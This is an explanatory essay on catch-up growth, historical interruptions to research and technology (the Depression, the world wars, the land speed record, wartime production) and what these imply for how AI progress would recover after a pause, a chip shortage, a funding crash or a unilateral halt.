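A is the follower's level of technology, T is the frontier, and Φ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year. Φ is higher in a country with a better-educated workforce, because educated people understand and adopt new methods faster.

Suppose the frontier advances by 2 percent a year, Φ is 4 percent, and the follower starts at a third of the frontier. The gap is then twice the follower's level, so its technology grows by 8 percent a year at first.

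| Years from the start | Follower's technology relative to the frontier | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 48% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 57% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 64% | 2.3% |
| Long run | 67% | 2.0% |

Growth slows because there is less left to copy, even though the follower is as good at copying as before. The follower settles at two-thirds of the frontier, where it adopts new methods only as fast as the leader invents them. With Φ at 8 percent, it would settle at 80 percent of the frontier. With Φ at 1 percent, it would grow by 2 percent a year from the start and stay at a third of the frontier. This illustrates Abramovitz's point that a large gap does not help a country that cannot use foreign technology.

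### Japan's approach to the American level

*Lessons from the Japanese Miracle* (Okazaki 2015) compares Japanese and American GDP per person since 1870. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, shows how much faster GDP per person grew in Japan than in the United States.

| Year | Japanese GDP per person relative to the US | Average yearly gain since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
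| 1870 | 30% | |
| 1940 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 1945 | 11% | large fall |
| 1973 | 69% | about 7% |
| 1991 | 85% | 1.2% |

Japan did not regain its 1940 income until 1956, so much of the early growth was recovery from the war. Its income then kept rising relative to the American level, but more and more slowly. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) found that Japanese growth was 4 percentage points a year higher in 1950–87 than in 1900–29, but that the growth rate fell by about 1.8 points per decade after 1950. The Nelson-Phelps equation predicts this pattern, although borrowed technology was not the only source of growth. Japan also grew by moving farm workers into industry, and it was running out of workers to move. According to Okazaki, agriculture employed 36 percent of the workforce in 1955 and 6.5 percent by 1990.

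The size of the gap cannot explain why Japan gained so little before the war, when it had even more to copy, so Φ in the equation must have been much lower then. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott blame the prewar civil code, which let the head of a farming family keep his heir on the land. Okazaki doubts that fathers would have wanted to keep their heirs there when cities paid much better. He gives more weight to the job placement and banking systems that the government set up for the war and that kept working afterwards.

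The equation also cannot explain why Japan has grown so slowly since the early 1990s, because a follower that stops catching up should still grow as fast as the frontier. The end of catch-up growth therefore explains Japan's slowdown before 1990 better than its stagnation since.

### Interruptions to the follower and the leader

The equation gives different results depending on which country stops. Suppose the follower has settled at two-thirds of the frontier, and either it or the leader makes no progress for five years. The leader advances by 2 percent a year except when it is the one that stops, and it never makes up missed research. The table shows how far the follower's technology is below its counterfactual path.

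| Who stops for five years | When the interruption ends | 10 years later | 20 years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower | 9.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0 |
| The leader | 1.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |

If the follower stops, it loses a lot at once but then grows faster than usual, because the leader has widened the gap. If the leader stops, the follower loses little at first, since it still has a backlog of the leader's earlier advances to adopt. Its loss grows as the backlog shrinks, and eventually both are five years behind where they would have been. The same would apply to companies that follow a leading AI developer.

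This analysis assumes that the leader's own lag is permanent. In Jones's growth model, the lag would shrink if research capacity had kept growing during the interruption.

### The United States after 1929

The best historical evidence that a leader can recover fully comes from the Great Depression. The United States was already ahead in most of the important new technologies, so it could not rely on copying another country. Jones fits a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. Despite the Depression and a world war, the forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high, which is less than three years of growth. GDP per person grew by 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987.

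This is strong evidence against a very large permanent loss but not against a moderate one, because slightly faster growth after the war could have hidden it. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) gives growth of 1.75 percent a year for 1870–1929 and 1.95 percent for 1950–94. Over 44 years, that difference of 0.2 percentage points adds about 9 percent to income. If growth would have risen anyway, for instance because of better education, the Depression could have caused a permanent loss of that size and still left income near the old trend line.

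The return to trend is easier to understand if technology kept improving while output was low. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) argues that technology improved unusually fast. He compares TFP growth outside farming and government in two sets of data.

| Period | Kendrick's data | Solow's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 2.0% a year | 0.8% a year |
| 1929–41 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
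| 1941–48 | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Measured productivity growth depends heavily on the end year chosen. John Kendrick stopped at 1937 and found that productivity had grown more slowly than in the 1920s. But 14 percent of the workforce was still unemployed in 1937, and measured productivity tends to be low when firms use their capacity poorly. Field prefers 1941, when unemployment was below 10 percent. The government had spent only 2.5 percent of its 1941 to 1945 military budget by the end of that year, so war production is unlikely to explain the productivity gains.

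Companies also founded more research laboratories, averaging 73 a year from 1929 to 1936, compared with 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. Field (2026) reports in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that research employment rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Chemists and engineers mostly kept their jobs while construction workers lost theirs. DuPont developed nylon in these years. Public spending on roads, bridges and airports made transport and distribution more efficient.

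Firms usually cut research in a recession, but industrial research was still young in the 1930s and may have been growing too fast for even a depression to stop it. It might have grown faster in a healthy economy, so the figures do not show that the Depression was harmless to research.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute that the 1930s were the century's best decade. Kendrick's data don't fully adjust for rising education, so some of its benefits are counted as technological progress. Using better estimates of workers' skills, they find that TFP grew by 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973. This correction is convincing, but the ranking matters little for the recovery. Even at 1.86 percent a year, the same labour and capital could produce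 25 percent more in 1941 than in 1929. Without that growth, output at full employment in 1941 would have been about a fifth lower.

Technical change may still have paused briefly. *Believe it or not! The 1930s was a technologically progressive decade* uses an indicator based on the Library of Congress catalogue, which shows technical change slowing in the early 1930s and then accelerating sharply after 1934.

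### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War interrupted research more directly. It split scientists into an Allied camp and a German-led camp, and afterwards the Allies barred German and Austrian scientists from most international meetings, a boycott that formally ended in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses Harvard library stamps to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

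The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of work from their own countries. Scientists apparently did not know about the new papers. They kept citing the other camp's prewar papers, so hostility alone can't explain the drop.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this harmed research by comparing scientists whose fields had depended on the other camp's best work with scientists whose fields had not. For example, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research had gone to work from the opposing camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced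 fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, although German journals were arriving on time again by 1927. In the equation for new ideas, the number of researchers was much the same, but they had access to a smaller stock of ideas. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they controlled for war deaths.

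The loss may have been less permanent than it appears in the study. The study follows only scientists who already had university posts by 1914, so it leaves out younger researchers who could start with the newest work from both camps. It also ends only four years after the boycott ended.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compares the effects of losing researchers with those of losing their buildings. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombs later destroyed university facilities. Some departments lost many people and others lost many buildings, so Waldinger can estimate the two effects separately.

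| Loss | Immediate fall in research output | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10% of facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

Universities could replace their old buildings but could not easily replace leading scientists, who also trained students and attracted colleagues. The world lost less than German universities did, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

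Modern laboratories depend more on equipment, and some of it is as hard to replace as people. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched each affected laboratory head with a similar scientist elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16 percent less on average and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

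The lasting losses came from instruments and materials that the scientists had made themselves. One fire in California destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Recovery therefore depends more on whether replacing what was lost means repeating years of research than on whether the loss is physical. Scientists in older laboratories often recovered even after losing specialised instruments or materials, by moving to new topics.

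The Russian invasion of Ukraine is causing several of these losses at once. Ganguli and Waldinger estimate in *War and Science in Ukraine* that it reduced the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists by about 10 percent. The invasion damaged 22 percent of the top universities, and about 5 percent of the most productive scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation. If Germany's experience is a guide, the damage to buildings should matter less in the long run than the loss of scientists who never return.

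### Stopping production and stopping research

Output and knowledge can move in opposite directions, so a fall in GDP is a poor guide to how much technology a country has lost. During the Depression, American companies left factories idle but expanded their laboratories, and the country's output later returned close to its old trend. During the Second World War, production soared, but Field argues that manufacturing productivity fell because firms had to make unfamiliar goods and often ran short of materials. Much of what they learned was useful only for weapons that they stopped making in 1945, although radar and some other wartime advances had civilian uses.

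When research itself stopped or lost its people, the damage lasted longer than the interruption, as the growth models predict. But the evidence comes from particular groups of scientists, not from a worldwide halt. American biochemists could eventually read the German papers they had missed, because German biochemists had kept writing them. If research stopped everywhere, there would be no such papers to read. On the other hand, part of the lasting loss in these studies may come from scientists falling behind competitors who made the obvious discoveries first. A worldwide halt would not cause that loss, because nobody would make those discoveries in the meantime.

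## What happened to other technologies that were interrupted

A halt in a single technology is more like an interruption of AI than a recession is, because the rest of the economy carries on. If engineers stop improving a product while its components keep getting better, they may be able to catch up quickly once they resume. This unused capacity for fast progress is called an overhang. There are few clear historical examples, partly because interruptions with outside causes are rare and hard to identify in the data.

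### A search for catch-up growth

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological performance in 2023. The graphs came from 21 case studies of possible sudden advances and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly cover costs and production. Heninger looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then growth fast enough to return to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the later growth had to come from better inputs.

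The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily in the 1920s and 1930s, then stopped in 1939 as industry turned to war production. One new record followed in 1947, then none for 16 years. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963, Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at more than 407 mph, according to Michigan Public (2024). The record reached 434 mph in October 1964 and 600.6 mph in November 1965, in a run described in Motor Sport's *Race to 400mph*. AI Impacts (2019) calculates that the record rose by 1.8 mph a year before jet cars arrived and by 164 mph a year afterwards.

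This burst did not quite bring the record back to its prewar trend, and another pause followed. Part of the jump also came from counting a new kind of vehicle. According to Motor Sport, the rules in 1963 required four wheels, at least two of them driven by the engine, so Breedlove's three-wheeled jet car did not officially qualify. Donald Campbell's 403 mph was the only record above 400 mph recognised under those rules.

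The case also depended on unusual conditions. Aircraft makers paid for better jet engines, so engine progress did not depend on racing. Heninger adds that the record had little economic or military value. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car years earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

### Pauses with other causes

The bandwidth of optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, because it paused and then returned fully to trend, but nothing outside the technology caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger gain. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design approached its limits and sped up when physicists invented another.

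Such pauses are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 18 plateaus in 11 series, many of them decades long. These cases show that a technology can speed up after a long pause, but not that a pause caused by a ban or a war makes progress faster afterward.

Bans that were later lifted would be better tests, but there is little evidence on them. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while general industrial methods improved and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in cost. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines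 replaced the pause a year later. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before the pause.

Nobody expects American nuclear construction costs to return to their 1960s trend. Costs were falling in the middle of that decade, then rose sharply as safety regulation increased. Advocates of lighter regulation hope to cut them by a factor of ten, which would bring them back to their 1960s level. The trend from 1963 to 1966 was a fall of about 18 percent a year, and if it had continued to 2023, reactors would cost about a millionth of what they actually do. However, four years of data are a poor basis for a 57-year projection. Regulators also never removed the restrictions, so this case is not evidence of what happens when an interruption ends.

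The naval treaties between the world wars are a more disputed example. They restricted battleships until 1936, while aircraft and engines kept improving. In one dataset, the US Navy's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Some readers of Heninger's survey saw this as an overhang, especially because new aircraft carriers could use the better aircraft. Heninger found a similar pattern in at most one other great power, Italy. The data also mix warships with support vessels and are wrong by about a factor of ten in places. A more basic problem is that tonnage mainly reflects naval spending. The United States was at war, so it would have built many ships even without an earlier treaty.

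Heninger concludes that catch-up growth after an outside interruption is at least uncommon, but the search supports a weaker conclusion. Heninger first looked for graphs with the shape of a recovery and only then checked what had caused the pause, so the search could miss interruptions followed by ordinary growth. Nobody knows how many of the several hundred graphs contain a real interruption, so the one partial match does not show how often technologies recover from one. Many of the series also had no clear trend to return to.

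### Computing since 1850

Computing has one of the longest performance records of any technology. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated the speed and cost of calculation from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. The table shows growth in computing power per dollar, calculated from the estimated fall in the inflation-adjusted price of computing.

| Period | Growth in computing power per dollar |
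|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% a year |
| 1945–55 | 57% |
| 1955–65 | 53% |
| 1965–75 | 44% |
| 1975–85 | 24% |
| 1985–95 | 110% |
| After 1995 | 84% |

These figures show no delay in computing from the Second World War. Growth jumped to a new rate around 1944, as electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. The evidence on the Depression is much weaker. Nordhaus considers only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. The summary figures also combine all the years from 1900 to 1939. A pause of several years in the 1930s, or a burst of progress, could easily go unnoticed.

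The slow growth in computing power per dollar after 1965 looks more like an interruption, but a new, faster trend explains the later figures at least as well as a recovery does. If computing power per dollar had kept growing at its 1945–65 rate, it would have been about 20 times higher in 1985 than it was, a lag of almost seven years. By 1995, it was back on that path. Growth stayed well above its old rate after that, whereas catch-up growth should end once the technology has caught up. Nordhaus also left the cause of the slowdown open, so there is no good reason to attribute it to an outside interruption.

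### Technology costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used many technologies at once instead of looking for individual recoveries. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift, like the simplest unit-root model of GDP. After t years, it is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and each n is one year's random shock. Every past shock stays in the cost in full. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line with independent errors, in which case only the current year's shock matters.

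The cost of solar modules fell by about 10 percent a year between 1980 and 2013. Suppose it had stayed flat for five years, ending up about 65 percent above its trend. In the straight-line model, the cost returns to the trend as soon as the halt ends. In the random walk model, it starts falling again at the old rate but stays permanently about 65 percent above the old trend, or five years behind it.

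To see which model fits better, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies with falling costs, from transistors to Japanese beer. At each past date, they used the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. If costs follow a random walk, the average squared error should be

(m−1) ÷ (m−3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used, in this case five. The error is measured relative to the estimated variance of the technology's yearly shocks. The term τ comes from new shocks that accumulate, and τ² ÷ m comes from misjudging the drift. The factor in front allows for estimating the variance from so few observations. The expected squared error is 2.4 one year ahead and 60 ten years ahead. If shocks faded quickly, the errors would grow much more slowly.

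The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks tend to continue in the same direction:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

The best match is at θ = 0.63. At that value, an unexpected 1 percent rise in cost grows to about 1.6 percent the following year and stays there. Estimates of θ from the individual series average about 0.25, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

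These results are good evidence against a rapid return to trend, but not against a slow one. Many of the series contain only 15 or 20 years of data, too few for a useful unit root test on any single technology. The model also treats all shocks alike, and most were probably ordinary changes in materials, prices and designs, not years in which work stopped while better inputs accumulated. The random walk is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for an interrupted technology, but evidence about the technology's inputs could override it.

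### Time and experience in wartime production

The random walk does not explain why costs fall. In Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, they fall as producers gain experience, measured by the total number of units made so far. An interruption of production then delays progress. If costs instead fall because of research and improvements elsewhere, they can keep falling while the factory is closed. A formula that allows for both is

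cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

where Z is cumulative production, b is the effect of experience and a is the rate at which costs fall with time alone.

In normal times, the effects of cumulative production and time are hard to separate. Production of a successful product tends to grow exponentially, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises at an almost constant rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time. Causation can also run from price to production, because lower prices attract more buyers.

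*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gets around both problems by using American military production in the Second World War. Military needs, not low prices, determined most orders, and production rose and then fell. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the next spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

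| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Effect of doubling cumulative production | Share of the fall that goes with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | −14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | −4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 0.8% | −7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore contributed roughly equally, and the study's published version (2022) reaches the same conclusion. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle also found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, unlike at Ford.

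If the two effects are equal, closing a factory for five years would delay its cost reductions by about two and a half years, provided production resumes at its old level and growth rate. If production instead resumed at the level it would have reached without the closure, the delay would shrink over time, because the missing experience would become a smaller share of the total.

This calculation assumes that the factors that lowered costs over time keep operating during the closure. In the wartime data, these include research, better machinery and lessons from other industries. Federal research grew very quickly during the war, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures to isolate its effect. A halt to research as well as production would remove much of the cost reduction they attribute to time.

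A surge in demand after an interruption might speed up progress. *Learning by necessity* examines American aircraft plants during the war and finds that plants with spare capacity met new orders mainly by using more of it. Plants already near their limits became more productive by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism. But the plants were making aircraft that engineers had already designed, so their gains are weak evidence about how quickly anyone could make up for missing inventions.

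## What an interruption of AI progress would and would not recover

*Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, describes two simple models of a pause in AI development. In the first, an underlying curve determines what developers could build at each date, and a company that stops for two years jumps back to the curve when it resumes. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause makes every later advance two years late. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

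One of the essay's questions helps to separate the two models: how good would an AI system have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much computing power as OpenAI later used for GPT-4? If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, a company could catch up after a pause mainly by using more chips. If it would have been much worse, progress also depended on what researchers learned in between, and more chips alone could not make up for a pause.

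No experiment can test how far AI progress would recover after a halt, but growth models suggest that its lag behind the earlier trend would shrink only if research capacity had kept growing during the halt. Recovery therefore depends on what happens to each research input in that time.

### What happens to each input

The supply of chips is the input most likely to keep growing during an interruption. A ban on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or engineers from designing better ones. Chips that companies already own remain usable, like machines that stand idle in a recession. New chips add to research capacity, as extra researchers do in Jones's growth model. Jet engines kept improving while attempts on the land speed record had stopped.

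A pause would not erase the algorithms researchers have already found, but it might stop the search for new ones. If the rules forbid only the largest training runs, researchers can still test ideas on small models, although AI Impacts notes that some improvements work or become worthwhile only at large scale. If research stops everywhere, developers will have no new algorithms to copy when the pause ends.

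During an interruption, researchers may lose skills or leave. Those who continue with smaller models stay in practice, but those who move to other fields may not return. German universities never fully made up for the scientists they lost in the 1930s. Companies also learn by doing large training runs, much as wartime factories lowered their costs through experience. A run of 10^28 calculations would go better if the company had done one a tenth as large a year earlier.

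Investment could grow, stall or fall. Investors who expect a short pause may keep building data centres to be ready when it ends. Those who expect a long pause, or another one soon after, have reason to hold back, as do investors in countries where a civil war may resume.

Data from use keep accumulating as long as people can use existing models, but whether the data help later depends on the rules of the interruption. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would forbid companies to train on customer data, because otherwise they could make progress through their products. It also warns that companies might generate training data during a pause and store them for later.

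The table shows the likely direction of each input in four kinds of interruption.

| Input | Ban on large training runs | Loss of chip supply | Funding crash | Leader halts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Keep growing | Stop growing | Grow slowly | Keep growing |
| Algorithms | Improve more slowly | Improve more slowly | Improve more slowly | Improve mainly at followers |
| Researchers | Mostly stay | Mostly stay | Many leave | Some move to rivals |
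| Investment | Depends on expected length | Goes into rebuilding | Falls | Moves towards rivals |
| Data from use | Keep growing | Limited by available chips | Keep growing | Keep growing |

### A training pause while chip-making continues

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between two milestones. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The speed of progress is

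speed = φ(F) × √(compute used for research)

where F is the capability of the best model and φ(F) measures how much that model helps with research. Compute doubles every six months. Because of the square root, research capacity doubles only every 12 months.

After a 12-month pause, the company therefore has twice the research capacity it had when it stopped. If it pauses at the start, work that would have taken 18 months takes just over 11, and the company finishes 5.2 months late. If it pauses in month 17, only one month of work remains. Doubled capacity cuts this to about half a month, so the company finishes 11.5 months late. The table applies Gan's formula to other starting dates.

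| Start of a 12-month pause | Delay at the end, compute keeps growing | Delay at the end, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| Month 6 | 7.0 months | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| Month 17 | 11.5 months | 12 months |

In the last column, the company resumes with the capacity it had before the pause, so it finishes later by the full length of the pause, as in Stein-Perlman's second model. The results in the other column never quite match his first model, in which the company catches up at once.

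A late pause delays the finish more only because it leaves less time to catch up. If AI kept improving in the same way past the finish, the lag would keep shrinking no matter when the pause began. For the same reason, after an early pause the company reaches its first new advance 12 months late, but the halfway point of Gan's capability scale only about six months late. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, a pause at the start would delay the finish by only about two months.

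AI's help with research does not affect these delays. In the model, the best AI at the end makes research ten times as fast as at the start, with the same compute. But this help depends on capability, so the company gets it at the same stage of development with or without a pause. The speedup does mean that a delay of a few months can leave the company very far behind in capability at a given date. At month 18, when it would have finished without the pause, a company that paused at the start is less than a quarter of the way up the capability scale.

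These numbers describe a scenario whose magnitudes Gan calls judgments rather than estimates. Gan takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, and the growth of compute and the square root are also assumptions.

### Losing chips or the factories that make them

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could cut off the supply of chips. Losing data centres would have a very different effect from losing factories. If half of all installed chips were destroyed in Gan's scenario, but factories went on producing as many new ones as before, compute would be 50 percent below its counterfactual path at first, 25 percent after six months and 12.5 percent after a year. The lost chips would matter less over time because the total is growing so fast. A country that loses ordinary capital recovers much more slowly.

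Suppose chip factories produce nothing for 12 months, so compute stops growing while researchers continue to use existing chips. If compute then starts doubling every six months again, Gan's development period ends 7.1 months late, compared with 5.2 months late if all research stops for a year while chips accumulate. For later advances, the lag from the research pause shrinks towards zero, but the lag from the factory stoppage approaches 12 months because compute stays a year behind. Only a period of unusually fast chip production could close that gap.

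Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study a milder case, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They measure AI by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that it can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled every seven months.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. New algorithms come from experiments, according to Jones's equation for new ideas, with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, which gives

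growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. Similarly, an economy whose growth rate falls permanently drops further behind its earlier trend over time.

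The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use similar methods but different amounts of compute. As predicted, time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this result decisive, and they describe their scenario as mainly illustrative. They also assume that neither human nor AI research labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

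### A crash in funding

In a funding crash, investors lose confidence and AI companies can no longer pay for rapid expansion. Compute growth slows even if no factories are destroyed, because companies order fewer chips and chip-makers postpone new plants. Suppose compute grows at half its usual rate for three years and then resumes its usual rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI ends up a year and a half behind and stays there, unless compute later grows faster than it did before the crash.

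This resembles the lasting loss of output after a banking crisis. Companies would probably cut research too, although American industrial research kept growing during the Depression.

A crash would also slow the rest of the economy's adoption of existing AI, but most of that loss should be recoverable. The missing research would be harder to make up, because investors cannot buy years of experience when they return.

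### A halt by the leader alone

If only the leading country stops, others can continue, but they may depend heavily on the leader. According to the AI Futures Project, much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in the United States and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

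Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows what would have to be true for both figures to hold. The follower's progress has two parts:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

As in the Nelson-Phelps equation, copying closes a fixed share δ of the gap between follower and leader each period, here a month. After the leader stops, the follower gains less from copying as the gap shrinks, until its progress comes only from its own research. If δ is 10.6 percent and copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

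The 12 months are therefore an input to the model, not a finding, and the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying depends strongly on the assumed lead. In a simpler version with constant research speed, that share is 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what either country can do.

If the scenario is roughly right, the best AI in the world would not improve for a year after the leader halted. The follower would then advance at only about 13 percent of the speed the leader could manage at the same capability and date. For the world as a whole, the halt would therefore resemble a general training pause, and the leader could catch up afterwards with the compute it had gained, though it would certainly lose its lead.

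By contrast, a follower that had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. It would need less than six months because compute has grown since the leader was at the same point.

The growth of compute also matters when both countries stop. A follower that secretly resumed after a one-year pause would need 8.6 months to reach the leader's frozen level, instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The gap in capability would be the same, but the added compute would let the follower achieve more with each month of research.

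### Feedback from AI progress to its inputs

In Gan's scenario, compute grows at the same rate whether or not AI improves. In reality, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the first months of 2026. Some of this growth comes from new customers for existing models and would continue in a pause, but the rest depends on better models.

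As in the growth models, research capacity that depends on past progress cannot help make up a delay. If half of the growth in research capacity in Gan's scenario came from AI progress, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end by 7.6 months instead of 5.2. If all of the growth did, the delay would be the full 12 months.

AI Impacts lists several other links of this kind. Progress attracts investors and talented researchers, and capable models can generate useful training data. Frightening capabilities could also slow progress by turning the public against AI and leading to new restrictions. On balance, AI Impacts expects the feedback to speed up progress, which makes a full return to the old path after a pause less realistic.

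AI also does part of the research directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of this acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the new pace is 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and it is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

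METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This counts against the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress speeds up only when growth in compute does, although their measure of compute also includes compute for experiments. If AI labour can substitute for compute, a shortage of chips would delay progress less than they predict.

The effect of a pause depends on whether companies may still use their existing AI. If they may, they resume with the same help they had when they stopped. But they have missed the improvements that AI would have made to AI during the pause. Unlike better chips, which chip-makers supply, those improvements don't come from outside the companies.

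These predictions come from models and from other kinds of interruption. No general pause in AI development has happened, so there is no recovery to compare them with. Recovery could be much faster than in an economy, taking months instead of decades, because AI compute grows so quickly.

### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

People worried about dangerous AI may not want progress to recover quickly after a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes the fear that a pause would create an overhang of unused hardware. A six-month pause might slow the improvement of algorithms a little, but it would not slow hardware. When it ended, companies would rush to use the accumulated hardware, and AI would improve in one giant jump instead of gradually. Developers would then have less chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems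 before building stronger ones.

The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about international agreements, which could last for years. It compares the compute left unused under an agreement to "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement therefore includes a threat to destroy compute.

One reply is that a pause would also weaken demand for chips. Chip-makers expand because AI companies keep ordering more chips, which they do because they expect better models to earn more. If a pause removes that expectation, the overhang grows more slowly. This reply is stronger for a long or complete halt than for a short ban on the largest training runs. During a short ban, companies would still need chips to serve existing customers, and factories already under construction would probably open anyway.

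Gan's scenario suggests a fast but not instant recovery. A year's pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing during it, because the company would spend less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the probability, because the company would be holding an already dangerous model for a year. Both results assume that faster progress does not make each step disproportionately more dangerous, an assumption that people who worry about an overhang doubt.

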